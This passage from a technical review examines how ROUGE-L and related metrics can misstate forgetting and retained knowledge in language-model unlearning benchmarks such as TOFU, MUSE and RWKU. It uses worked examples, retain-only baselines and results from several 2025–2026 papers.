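1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set, so that comparing the copy with the original shows which sentences become more probable through learning that material.
2. They take a sentence from the forget set and have the original model continue it.
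3. They search for a version of the continuation whose embedding (the list of numbers with which the model represents a text) is far from the embeddings of the forget set. They then have the model rephrase it, choosing words by a weighted mix of the two models' probabilities that favours the fine-tuned copy. They repeat this step several times.
4. They keep the result only if it passes three filters. Fine-tuning on the forget set must have raised its probability by more than it did for the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences. Its average distance from its 100 nearest forget-set sentences must be more than 1.5 times the usual distance. The original model must also find it about as probable as ordinary forget-set sentences, which removes gibberish.

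This surrogate set can be small, and Jia and colleagues used 100 sentences for each comparison. They tested three model families (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta) on three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments from a news site platform, and the biology texts from WMDP. They applied NPO and RMU separately to each combination of model and forget set, which gave 18 unlearned models.

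Seven metrics were computed on both the forget set and the surrogate set. One is the probability of the sentence. Three are membership inference scores, called zlib ratio, Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++. Orthogonalization estimates the weight change that unlearning made, reverses it, and measures how probable the sentence becomes. Logit lens reads the model's predictions from an earlier layer, in case unlearning suppressed the text only in later ones. Memorization searches for a prompt that makes the model reproduce a given sentence and counts the tokens that match.

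ROUGE is not among the seven. Memorization is the closest because it also compares generated text with a stored text. Jia and colleagues left out question answering because, they argued, nobody could realistically write questions covering everything that can be inferred from a forget set.

They called a metric inconsistent if its average on the two sets differed by more than half a pooled standard deviation (a measure of the spread within the sets). This happened in 77 of the 126 combinations of metric and unlearned model (61.1%). From a count of their results, the surrogate sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set in 68 of these cases and more forgotten in the other nine. The novel accounts for 38 of the 77. Memorization was inconsistent for 16 of the 18 models, more often than any other metric, and the surrogate sentences always looked less forgotten.

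Jia and colleagues suggest that unlearning may mostly affect the exact sentences used in training, which would produce this pattern. They add that a good metric for copyright or safety should still detect the problem. But the experiment does not show that a fact survives in new words while its ROUGE-L score falls, because the surrogate sentences are not rewordings of particular facts and nobody asked the models questions.

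Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. A language model wrote the surrogate sentences, and models tend to assign such text high probability whether or not they were trained on the forget set. Scoring the same sentences with a retain-only model would show how much of the gap this explains, but Jia and colleagues excluded metrics that need such a model because they take too many resources. The gap also depends on how far the surrogate sentences must be from the forget set. With the usual minimum distance instead of 1.5 times that distance, the differences for Llama-3 were much smaller, and some were near zero.

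A preliminary experiment with fan fiction is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then unlearned one novel. Min-K% Prob, a membership test, tended to indicate that the fan fiction least similar to the novel was not forgotten. They count this as a failure of the metric, since the stories are built on the novel. But the model had trained on the fan fiction directly, which is what a membership test is meant to detect.

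### The same error on the retain set

When a model gives a correct answer in new words, its low ROUGE score makes unlearning look more successful on the forget set, and more harmful on the retain set, than it was. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from TOFU. The paper's unlearning method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), takes a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set, fine-tunes that copy on the forget set, and subtracts the resulting weight change from the final model. In the examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about retained authors correctly after MSA, but in different words from the stored answers, so its ROUGE-L scores made it look as if it had lost the knowledge.

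Rewording correct answers can lower TOFU's model utility, since three of its nine values are ROUGE-L recalls. Suppose all nine are 0.9 before unlearning. If the model then rewords its answers about the retained authors, and ROUGE-L recall on those questions falls to 0.5, utility falls to 0.83. If it also rewords its answers about real authors and world facts, and all three recalls fall to 0.5, utility falls to 0.71, although the model still answers every question correctly. On the forget set, the same change of style would lower ROUGE-L and look like better forgetting. An unlearning method that only changes how the model writes could thus appear to trade utility for forgetting.

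Gradient difference and NPO are usually combined with ordinary training on the stored retain answers, which reinforces their exact wording. A method that preserves the facts in some other way doesn't get this help, so part of its disadvantage in ROUGE-L may come from different wording. Training on the retain answers also makes the error from changed wording smaller on the retain set than on the forget set, where the forget loss disrupts the phrasing.

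Rezaei and colleagues scored retain-set answers by meaning instead of text overlap. They gave GPT-4o the unlearned model's answer and several candidates, and asked which candidate's facts were closest. The candidates were the stored answer, a retain-only model's answer, and several deliberately wrong answers. An answer counts as retained if GPT-4o picks either of the first two. With 10% of the authors to forget, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.00 before unlearning, 0.91 after MSA with the instruction-tuned model as the earlier copy, and 0.83 after NPO. Their separate utility score covers only real authors and world facts, so rewording on the retain set cannot lower it. The GPT-4o measure may be lenient, since an answer with the right birthplace and the wrong year could still be closest to the stored one.

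### Reworded answers and reworded questions

Papers on unlearning often discuss paraphrasing without separating two problems. One is a scoring error. If an unlearned model answers the original question with "Paris is the capital of France", it has produced the fact, even if it gets a low score because its wording differs from the reference answer. A researcher can correct the error by rescoring the same answer with a better method.

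Suppose the model replies "Lyon" to "What is the capital of France?" but "Paris" to "Which French city is the seat of government?" A low score for the first reply is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the fact. No change of scoring would reveal that the model still has it, so the researcher has to ask more questions.

On LPF, Singh and colleagues' worst-case accuracy exceeded accuracy on the original questions by up to 43 percentage points for unlearned models, with the largest gap for RMU. The gap was 31 points for the original model, before any unlearning. Much of the gap therefore comes from having many attempts at each question, and only the part beyond the original model's gap could be evidence that unlearning hid the fact.

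They also tried other kinds of question. One was a sentence with a blank to fill in, and another gave the first few letters of the answer, such as "Per" for Perboewatan. These raised the result by at most one point when the test already included the reworded questions.

The two problems can occur together, since a model often borrows its phrasing from the question. Asked "What is France's capital?", it may reply "France's capital is Paris." Against the usual reference, this reply has a recall of 0.50 because rouge_score matches three words in the same order. A study that rewords its questions but scores the replies with ROUGE-L against a single stored answer may therefore elicit the fact without counting it.

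## False retention: the reference's wording without its fact

ROUGE-L can also err by giving a high score to an answer that lacks the fact. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) use an author's place of birth as an example in *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*, an earlier version of their paper on MSA. A model may reply in the expected form, that the author was born in such a place, but name the wrong place. They argue that this answer shows successful forgetting as much as an unrelated sentence would, because only a small part of an answer carries the fact. ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, so the wrong answer gets credit for all the other words.

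### Where the shared words come from

The question already contains most of the reference answer's words other than the fact itself. "What is the capital of France?" contains every word of "The capital of France is Paris" except "Paris", so a model can repeat the rest without knowing anything about France. TOFU's reference answers are likely to overlap with their questions in the same way. When Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the author profiles, they asked for answers that were "detailed and self-contained" and for questions that gave the author's full name. A self-contained answer has to say whom and what it is about, so it repeats much of the question.

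Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer in such sentences. When 20 authors are to be forgotten, the other 180 still have 3,600 question-answer pairs in the same style, and many unlearning methods keep training on them. The model can forget the profession of an author's father but still start its answer with "Her father is a". A retain-only model learns the same habit from those pairs.

Other words match by chance. "The population of Norway is growing" has a recall of 0.50 against the Paris reference, because both sentences contain "the", "of" and "is" in that order.

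### Two wrong answers with high scores

Rezaei and colleagues give two examples from TOFU's forget set. The answers come from Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning with MSA.

| Stored answer | Answer after unlearning | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The author born in [place] on [date] is named Moshe Ben-David. | The full name of the author born in [place] on [date] is Yehuda Amichai. | 0.75 |
| [Author] is most known for his writings in the French literature genre. | [Author] is most known for his writings in the magical realism genre. | 0.87 |

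The first author was born in Tel Aviv, Israel, on 05/25/1930, a date that rouge_score splits into three words. It splits the second author's name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, into four. Counted this way, the recalls are 12/16 and 13/15. In the first example, all 12 matching words appear in the question. The model added only the name of a real Israeli poet, a reasonable guess for an author from Tel Aviv. The correct name alone, "Moshe Ben-David", would score 3/16, or 0.19.

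The retain-only model gave the same sentence about Yehuda Amichai, word for word. It also chose magical realism for the second author, but wrote that he "is most renowned for his contributions to the genre". That answer has a recall of 10/15, or 0.67. The two models named the same wrong genre, but their recall differs by 0.20 because only one of them wrote "known for his writings".

The examples Rezaei and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem are more extreme than average. A wrong answer that copies the whole frame scores (m − f)/m, which is often above 0.8 for a full sentence. Over a whole forget set, models that lack the facts score about half that.

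### The score of a model that never learned the facts

The clearest measurement comes from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with two TOFU authors to forget. Rezaei and colleagues report a forget-set ROUGE-L of 0.93 for the model before unlearning and 0.40 for the retain-only model. The lower score is a floor, because a model with none of the facts reaches it merely by answering in the usual style. The retain-only score stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 across experiments with 2, 10 or 20 authors to forget and models of one, seven and eight billion parameters.

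Zero is therefore the wrong target if unlearning is supposed to produce a model like the retain-only one. The useful part of the scale in this experiment runs from 0.40 to 0.93. Gradient difference ended at 0.61. Measured from the 0.40 floor, the model kept (0.61 − 0.40)/(0.93 − 0.40), or 40%, of the overlap that came from learning about these authors, rather than the almost two thirds that the raw score suggests.

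The top of the scale varies more between models than the floor does. After training on all of TOFU, OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.71, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99. A score of 0.50 after unlearning would mean that 38% of the learned overlap remains in OLMo but 18% in Llama.

Subtracting the floor corrects the zero point but not the errors on individual answers. Rezaei and colleagues also applied their GPT-4o comparison to the forget set, with the same kinds of candidates as on the retain set. For gradient difference in the two-author experiment, GPT-4o picked the stored answer on 67% of the questions, compared with 95% before unlearning and 22% for the retain-only model. On that measure, the model kept 62% of what it had learned, not 40%. With only 40 questions, each one moves the percentages by 2.5 points, but the gap is too large for one or two odd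 answers to explain.

The floor also depends on the form of the test. It is close to zero when the stored answer is a bare name such as "Bridget Bishop", since the answer has no other words to match. When models continue passages from the MUSE novels, there is no question to repeat, and retain-only models scored 0.16 and 0.17, against 0.65 and 0.49 for the models before unlearning. Some of the retain-only models' overlap may not be chance, because the novels may have been in the underlying models' pretraining data.

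On questions about the novels to be forgotten, Rezaei and colleagues found no significant difference between the model trained on those novels and the retain-only model, and left the scores out. Pretraining is also the likely reason for the lack of difference. Without a gap between these two models, scores on these questions could not have shown whether unlearning had worked.

### Questions a model can guess

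Part of the floor comes from correct answers. Singh and colleagues list four yes-or-no questions from TOFU's forget set, including whether Kalkidan Abera's books are available in other languages and whether Takashi Nakamura has received international recognition. The correct answer to all four is yes, so a model that says yes to every question about an author's success would get them all right without having been trained on any information about these authors.

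Suppose again that the stored answer is "Yes, her books are available in other languages". A model that knows nothing about the author might well reply "Yes, her books are available in several languages", which has a recall of 7/8. The high ROUGE-L score is appropriate, since the reply contains the fact word and most of the rest, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model remembers the author. A model judge would make the same mistake, because the reply is correct.

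Changing the scoring method does not help with yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. Evaluators can compare the unlearned model with a retain-only model, which guesses equally well, or leave the questions out, as Singh and colleagues did when they built LPF. Other questions can also contain hints that help a model guess. For example, a question that mentions Taipei makes some professions, names and book topics more likely than others.

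It is unclear how much of TOFU's floor is due to chance. GPT-4o matched the retain-only model's answers to the stored ones on 18% to 22% of the forget questions in the Llama-3.2-1B experiments, but on only 1% for OLMo-2-7B. The list of candidates also included the retain-only model's own answer, so these figures may reflect how ties were handled more than chance.

### Scores below the floor

The table gives Rezaei and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors to forget, in order of ROUGE-L. The model scored 0.94 before unlearning, and the retain-only model scored 0.38. Several unlearned models scored lower than the retain-only model. The task vector method resembles MSA, but it estimates the weight change from the final model instead of an earlier copy. UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. The last three columns come from GPT-4o's choices. On the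 retain set, an answer counts as kept if GPT-4o chose either the stored answer or the retain-only model's answer.

| Method | ROUGE-L, forget set | Stored answer picked, forget set | Retain-only model's answer picked, forget set | Answers kept, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 0.21 | 15% | 25% | 46% |
| RMU | 0.25 | 15% | 10% | 97% |
| NPO | 0.31 | 34% | 25% | 92% |
| UNDIAL | 0.31 | 48% | 26% | 89% |
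| MSA | 0.37 | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 54% | 21% | 90% |

The task vector has the lowest score, but this is largely a sign of damage, since it has also lost more than half of the answers it was supposed to keep. A case in MUSE is more drastic. Gradient difference lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on passages from the forgotten novels to 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the retain-only model, but it also lowered the model's score on questions about the retained books from 0.62 to 0.21.

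RMU ranks second, and its retain-set figure is excellent. Rezaei and colleagues report that it often refuses to answer questions about the forgotten authors, and a refusal shares few words with the reference. RMU also behaves less like the retain-only model than any other method in the table. They note that a refusal may reveal that a question belongs to the forget set, because a model never trained on the author would have guessed.

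UNDIAL's results are the most troubling in the table. Its score is below that of a model without the facts, yet GPT-4o picked the stored answer on almost half of the questions. This would happen if the answers kept the fact in new words, or if some answers were correct and others were damaged.

Even when a model is fluent and otherwise intact, a score well below the floor suggests over-forgetting, meaning that unlearning has pushed the model away from words an ignorant model would use, including harmless ones from the question. Ranking methods by lowest ROUGE-L favors this, along with refusals and damage. Rezaei and colleagues argue against relying on ROUGE-L, but they still mark every score at or below the floor as equal to or better than the ideal. In the two-author experiment, UNDIAL gets full marks for 0.31 and NPO gets 94% for 0.43, although NPO's score is much closer to the retain-only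 model's 0.40.

Measuring the distance from the floor in both directions would remove that oddity and put MSA first in the table, which agrees with GPT-4o's choices. But it would put gradient difference second, even though that method leaked more stored answers than any other. An average can match the floor by accident. If a model recites 31% of the answers word for word and writes nonsense with a recall of 0.10 for the rest, its mean is 0.38, the same as the retain-only score.

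The case against a target score of zero also depends on defining unlearning as imitating a retain-only model. A developer who wants a model to stay silent about a dangerous topic may prefer refusals to plausible guesses, and then a score far below the floor is not a fault. Rezaei and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to the developer's priorities. The floor is the better target for erasing someone's data, because the request is for a model that never saw it.

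### Comparing with the retain-only model's answers

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed reference answer may be the wrong thing to compare with if the aim is to match the retain-only model. The argument is mainly against TOFU's forget quality, which is based on the probabilities that models give to stored answers. The paper did not test ROUGE, but ROUGE also depends on a fixed reference.

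In their main example, Cho and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and then applied gradient ascent to 1% of the authors. Forget quality, computed as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value so that 0 is the best possible result, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet when asked about the occupations of one forgotten author's parents, the model still answered, in the exact words of the reference, that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. TOFU's formula uses a paraphrase of the stored answer, and the unlearned model gave these paraphrases probabilities similar to those from the retain-only model. When Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

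This is strong evidence that the score depends on the choice of reference. It is weaker evidence that the model would have passed, because −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which is still evidence that the two models differ. ROUGE-L would also have done better here, because the model repeated the stored answer and so had a recall of 1, which nobody would have mistaken for forgetting.

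Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). For a question q, let p_r(x) be the probability that the retain-only model gives to an answer x, and p_u(x) the probability from the unlearned model. Then:

FADE = average over answers x drawn from p_r of log(p_r(x) / p_u(x)) + average over answers x drawn from p_u of log(p_u(x) / p_r(x))

FADE is 0 when the unlearned model and the retain-only model give every answer the same probability. Suppose the retain-only model, asked for the capital of France, says "Paris" 20% of the time by luck and "Lyon" otherwise. An unlearned model that says "Paris" 80% of the time has a FADE of 1.66. One that says it only 1% of the time has a FADE of 0.61, so the score also rises when a model gives the correct answer less often than the retain-only model does.

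To estimate the averages, they drew 100 answers per question from each model. They also compared retain-only models trained with different random seeds, which shows how low FADE can be expected to go. None of the five unlearning methods they tried on TOFU came close to that level. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or gradient difference moved further from the retain-only model as unlearning went on.

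In their sample answers, when asked for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, a retain-only model gave guesses such as videographer, dermatologist and accountant. A model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives". One unlearned with direct preference optimisation, which resembles NPO but also trains the model towards a preferred reply, mostly declined to answer. The unlearned models gave each of the retain-only model's ten most likely answers a probability of at most about one in a million.

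One answer from one retain-only model would be a poor substitute for the stored answer. The first retain-only model gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%. Two others, trained on the same data with different seeds, gave it about 6% and 0.2%, and both ranked a dermatologist in Taipei higher. Scoring these two by their overlap with the first model's most likely answer would penalize them for ordinary variation in training. The column in the table above that counts matches with the retain-only model's answer has the same problem, so MSA's 44% may understate how closely it imitates a model without the facts.

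FADE also has weaknesses as a test of whether a fact has leaked. It compares the probabilities of exact strings, so a model that makes the same guesses as the retain-only model in a different style gets a worse score. A leaked fact, a refusal and nonsense can all produce a large value. A model can be further from the retain-only model after unlearning than before, when it still knew everything. This can happen because its earlier answers were fluent, and a person who asked for erasure would be unlikely to consider the unlearned model worse.

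The practical objection to FADE is that it requires the retain-only model itself. Cho and colleagues call direct comparison "computationally expensive and often impractical", and they could do it because retain-only models for TOFU take little compute to make. Even there, the 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors require 40,000 sampled answers from each model. RWKU and WMDP have no retain-only model. A researcher could still get a rough floor for ROUGE-L by asking the original model similar questions about invented people and scoring its replies against invented answers. That floor would include overlap from question words and style, but not from a model's better guesses about real people.

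## Long, cut-off and garbled answers

ROUGE-L also depends on how much a model writes. A model that states the fact and then keeps writing can lose most of its F1 score. A model that can no longer write a sentence gets the same low score as one that has forgotten only the forget set.

### Extra words

Suppose an answer of n words contains the whole m-word reference, in order. The longest shared sequence is then the reference itself, so

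recall = m / m = 1

F1 = 2m / (n + m)

The second answer in the table below has 36 words and begins with the reference sentence. Its F1 is 12/42, or 0.29, exactly the same as the F1 of the bare answer "Paris". The scores follow the rules of rouge_score.

| Answer | Words | States the fact? | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | 6 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The capital of France is Paris. It lies on the Seine in the north of the country, has about two million inhabitants, and has been the seat of most French governments since the late Middle Ages. | 36 | yes | 1.00 | 0.29 |
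| Paris | 1 | yes | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The capital of France is Lyon, Marseille, Nice or Paris. | 10 | as one of four | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 6 | no | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Lyon. It is one of the largest cities in France and is known for its food. | 16 | no | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Recall has the opposite fault. It never falls when words are added to an answer, because extra words can't shorten the longest shared sequence. In the last row, the reply "Lyon" alone would have a recall of 0. The sentence after it doesn't mention a capital, but it contains "of", "France" and "is" in the same order as the reference answer, which raises recall to 0.5.

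Recent papers still use both ROUGE recall and ROUGE F1. *GROM* (2026), which presents a fast unlearning method that needs no gradients, reports recall on TOFU. *SIEVE* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, uses F1 to check whether the unlearned model can still answer open questions about people's profiles. If unlearning made that model's answers longer, its F1 would fall and it would seem to have lost knowledge it still had.

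### Evidence from hallucination detection

The practical importance of this is clearest in research on detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines detection methods using the public instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, not unlearned models. The two models answered about 11,600 questions from three standard datasets. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and a common shortcut is to count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3.

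By the formula above, an answer that contains the whole reference scores below 0.3 once n is more than about 5.7 times m. If the reference is one word, a six-word answer is long enough to fall below 0.3. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the stored answer is "1813". The model's answer, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", has 12 words and an F1 of 0.15. By contrast, "23 episodes" passes with 0.50 when the right answer is "24 episodes".

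*The Illusion of Progress* reports that ROUGE's most frequent error was scoring correct but wordy answers too low. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. The formula makes this nearly unavoidable. An answer of 100 tokens is roughly 75 English words, and it would have to contain every word of a 14-word reference to reach 0.3. Most reference answers to trivia questions are much shorter.

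The paper also compared two prompts. The first contained only the question and a request to answer as briefly as possible. The second added five sample questions with very short answers. The table gives the share of answers that counted as correct under the ROUGE threshold and the share that a model judge, GPT-4o mini, marked correct.

| Dataset and model | No samples: ROUGE | No samples: judge | Five samples: ROUGE | Five samples: judge |
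|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 7.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| NQ-Open, Llama | 24.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 29.0% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 58.8% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 69.4% |

On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, the samples more than doubled Mistral's accuracy by ROUGE, while its accuracy according to the judge fell slightly. The samples had mostly taught the model a format. An unlearning method with the reverse effect on format would cause a large drop in F1, which a reader would mistake for forgetting.

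Answer length alone could predict ROUGE's correctness labels. The paper measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only the length of Mistral's answers had an average AUROC of 0.91 with ROUGE's labels and 0.64 with the judge's. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length carries some information about correctness, but far less than ROUGE's labels suggest.

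These results apply to F1 with short references, so they are most relevant to unlearning tests that use both. They don't apply to TOFU and RWKU, which use recall.

### The case for recall, and lists of guesses

Ren and colleagues explain that unlearning researchers usually leave out precision because a model's output tends to contain extra material beyond the stored answer, and this "should not influence the measurement". That is right for the 36-word answer about Paris, since the remarks about the Seine don't make the leak of the fact any smaller.

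The argument depends on the extra material being harmless commentary. In "The capital of France is Lyon, Marseille, Nice or Paris", the extra words are competing answers, and they change what the reader learns. Recall is still 1.00, as it would be if the model had listed every city in France. F1 lowers the score to 0.75, which is still far too high for one right guess in four, and most of this credit comes from matching the words "The capital of France is".

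A bare reference removes the frame and makes the effect of guessing easier to calculate. Suppose the stored answer is "Paris", and a model that knows nothing picks k names at random from N equally likely cities and writes only those. It includes Paris with probability k/N, so

expected recall = k / N

expected F1 = (k / N) × 2 / (k + 1)

If the answer is one of 20 cities, a model guessing at random has an expected recall of 0.05 with one guess, 0.50 with ten, and 1 if it names all 20. Its expected F1 rises only from 0.05 with one guess to 0.095 with all 20. A model that doesn't know the fact can therefore get perfect recall by listing every city, but this less than doubles its expected F1.

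Extra material can also leak information. A model asked where an author it was meant to forget was born might add her father's profession and the title of her first book. These additions would not change recall against the stored birthplace, although a person who had asked for erasure would care about them a great deal. They would lower F1, which is worse, because the model would appear to have forgotten more.

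Recall is still the better choice if the only question is whether the fact appears somewhere in the answer, but it needs a check on length. The mean number of words per answer, before and after unlearning, would show whether a change in the score might come from a change in length. *GUARD* (2025), which restricts what a model may write as it answers, gives a partial check in its Harry Potter test by reporting recall together with BLEU, a precision-based overlap score from machine translation. If recall held steady while BLEU fell, longer answers would be one possible reason.

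### Limits on length

A cap on output length can cut off a fact that comes late in an answer. For example, "The capital of France, a country in western Europe with about 68 million inhabitants, is Paris" has a recall of 1 against the reference "The capital of France is Paris". A ten-word limit cuts the answer off after "with", and recall falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If the reference is only "Paris", recall falls from 1 to 0.

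If a length limit cuts off an answer before it reaches the fact, a better scoring method can't help, because a human reader wouldn't find the fact either. The limit also caps recall for long references. If only k words fit and the reference has more than that, say m, recall can't exceed k/m. With a limit of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, recall for a 50-word reference can't exceed 0.74, even if the model recites it perfectly.

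The 50-token limit that Singh and colleagues set for LPF leaves plenty of room for its short answers. It would cut off the fact only if the model wrote several lines of background first. They also ask each question in many versions, which helps because a fact that comes too late in one answer may come early in another. Researchers who ask each question only once could report what share of answers reached the limit. If that share rises after unlearning, truncation may account for part of the apparent forgetting.

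Models that write out their reasoning before answering make the problem worse, since the reasoning may use up the limit. Their long outputs are also harder to score by word order. *R-TOFU* (2025), an extension of TOFU to such models, describes a case in which the essential reasoning steps survived unlearning but appeared in a different order from the stored version, and ROUGE over the whole text was low. For example, suppose the stored reasoning has five steps of equal length with no words in common, and the model gives all five in reverse order. The longest shared sequence can cover only one step, so recall is 0.20, although nothing is missing.

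### Repetition

Unlearned models often repeat themselves, and repetition can raise an answer's recall when its words are in the wrong order. "Paris is the capital of France" has a recall of 0.67 against the usual reference. Written twice in a row, it has a recall of 0.83, because "is" in the second copy can follow "the capital of France" in the first. Written three times, it reaches 1.00, though the repetition adds no information. F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.56 to 0.50.

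If an answer contains every word of an m-word reference, in any order, repeating it m times gives a ROUGE-L recall of 1, because each copy supplies at least the next word of the reference. Wrong answers can also score high. A model that keeps repeating "The capital of France is" never names a city, but its recall against "The capital of France is Paris" is 0.83 however long it continues.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested repetition by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers. After four rounds, the AUROC of an unnamed hallucination detector rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on NQ-Open and from 0.84 to 0.92 on TriviaQA. The paper presents this as proof that repetition can manipulate ROUGE. The evidence is indirect, because these figures measure the detector's performance, not the answers' ROUGE scores. They do show that results in this kind of evaluation can improve when the text gets longer but its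 content stays the same.

### Nonsense that looks like perfect forgetting

If a model loops on a word that isn't in the reference, its overlap is zero. Gradient ascent can easily cause such looping, since nothing in its loss limits how far training pushes the model away from the forget set. Singh and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-3B on LPF. The unlearned model answered 0% of the forget questions correctly in any version, down from 76%, a perfect score for forgetting. It also answered 0% of the retain questions correctly, down from 60.1%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from random choice.

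The forget and retain figures come from a model judge, and the paper gives no ROUGE scores for this wrecked model. To detect repetition, the researchers measured the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the two-word and three-word sequences in its replies to everyday instructions. Entropy fell from 637 in the original model to 0 after gradient ascent, so the text must have been extremely uniform. Such text can share almost nothing with a reference such as "Bridget Bishop". The judge was told to answer "no" to gibberish and random repetition, so although ROUGE-L and a model judge can disagree about many answers, both treat nonsense as successful forgetting.

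Their RWKU experiments with Phi-3 Mini show how narrow the margin can be. The table gives the results of gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model. The forget column gives worst-case accuracy on direct questions, and the retain column gives average accuracy on questions about neighbouring knowledge. A model judge graded the answers for both columns.

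| Learning rate | Forget | Retain | MMLU | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.6% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 708 |
| 0.00000003 | 68.7% | 52.0% | 63.2% | 708 |
| 0.00000007 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 57.2% | 69 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 43 |

At the middle rate, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer questions, but its MMLU score fell by only about six points. Singh and colleagues explain that MMLU scoring compares the probabilities of the four options and doesn't require the model to write anything. A model can therefore rank the right option first and still be unable to write a sentence. The only ROUGE scores they report for gradient ascent on RWKU are for the lowest rate, at which the model still wrote normally.

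A forget score thus needs at least two other scores beside it, one for knowledge that should survive and one for the quality of the text. A text-quality score can miss problems too. After direct preference optimisation on RWKU, Phi-3 Mini's text scored 722 for variety, slightly higher than before unlearning, but its win rate against the original model was only 0.20.

*GUARD* measures fluency by perplexity on Wikitext, which is low when a model predicts ordinary encyclopedia text well. This would expose a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged throughout, but it would be less useful for one that writes nonsense only when asked about the forget set, because the test text contains no such questions. The variety measure has the same gap because it uses general instructions. Finding this damage requires looking at the answers to the forget questions.

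How researchers combine the scores also matters. *GROM* reports a forget score that includes one minus ROUGE-L and one minus the probability of the stored answer, so a model that outputs nonsense would score very well on it. But it also reports TOFU's model utility, which is zero if any of the nine values it combines is zero. *R-TOFU* trains each method for up to five epochs (passes through the training data) and reports results from the last epoch at which model utility is at least 0.6, so a method cannot improve its forget score by destroying the model.

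Ren and colleagues doubt that such benchmark measures are enough for a deployed model. They argue that developers already run their own tests before releasing a model, and that unlearning should count as acceptable only if performance on those tests stays stable.

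## Refusals and hedged answers

An unlearned model may also decline the question, or state the fact with a warning that it could be wrong. ROUGE-L only matches words, so it does not account for how "not" or "I don't know" changes the meaning of the rest of a sentence. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for four such replies against "The capital of France is Paris", with all text lowercased and punctuation removed.

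| Reply | Reference words matched | Recall | F1 | Gives the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | none | 0 | 0 | no |
| I do not know what the capital of France is. | the capital of france is | 0.83 | 0.63 | no |
| I am not certain, but I believe the capital is Paris. | the capital is paris | 0.67 | 0.47 | yes, with doubt |
| The capital of France is not Paris. | all six | 1.00 | 0.92 | no, it denies it |

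If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the refusal "I don't know" has a ROUGE recall of 0 because it shares no words with the reference. A longer refusal that repeats the question contains every reference word except "Paris", so it scores 5/6, the same as the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille". A hedged answer that names Paris but leaves out "of France", because the question already named the country, scores only 4/6. The denial "The capital of France is not Paris" gets a perfect score, since it contains the whole reference in order and recall ignores inserted words. F1 does lower the denial's score, but only by as much as for any other extra word.

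Only the hedged answer would tell a reader what the capital is, but it scores below both the polite refusal and the denial. Shortening the reference to "Paris" partly fixes this. Both refusals then score 0 and the hedged answer scores 1, but the denial still scores 1.

A refusal that repeats e of the frame words in order has a recall of e/m, which can range from 0 to (m − f)/m. Two models that refuse every question can therefore have mean scores of 0 and 0.83 on references like this one, if one repeats none of the frame words and the other repeats all of them.

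### Refusals that repeat the question

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, found this effect in answers on R-TOFU, which extends TOFU to models that write out their reasoning. In one of their examples, the model refuses by saying it lacks the background to explain how Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary's parents influenced his writing. This refusal contains nothing from the forget set, yet refusals of this form have a ROUGE-L of 0.20 to 0.40 against the stored answer.

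The top of that range matches the retain-only floor on TOFU, so a model that refuses every question in long sentences could also have a mean score at the floor.

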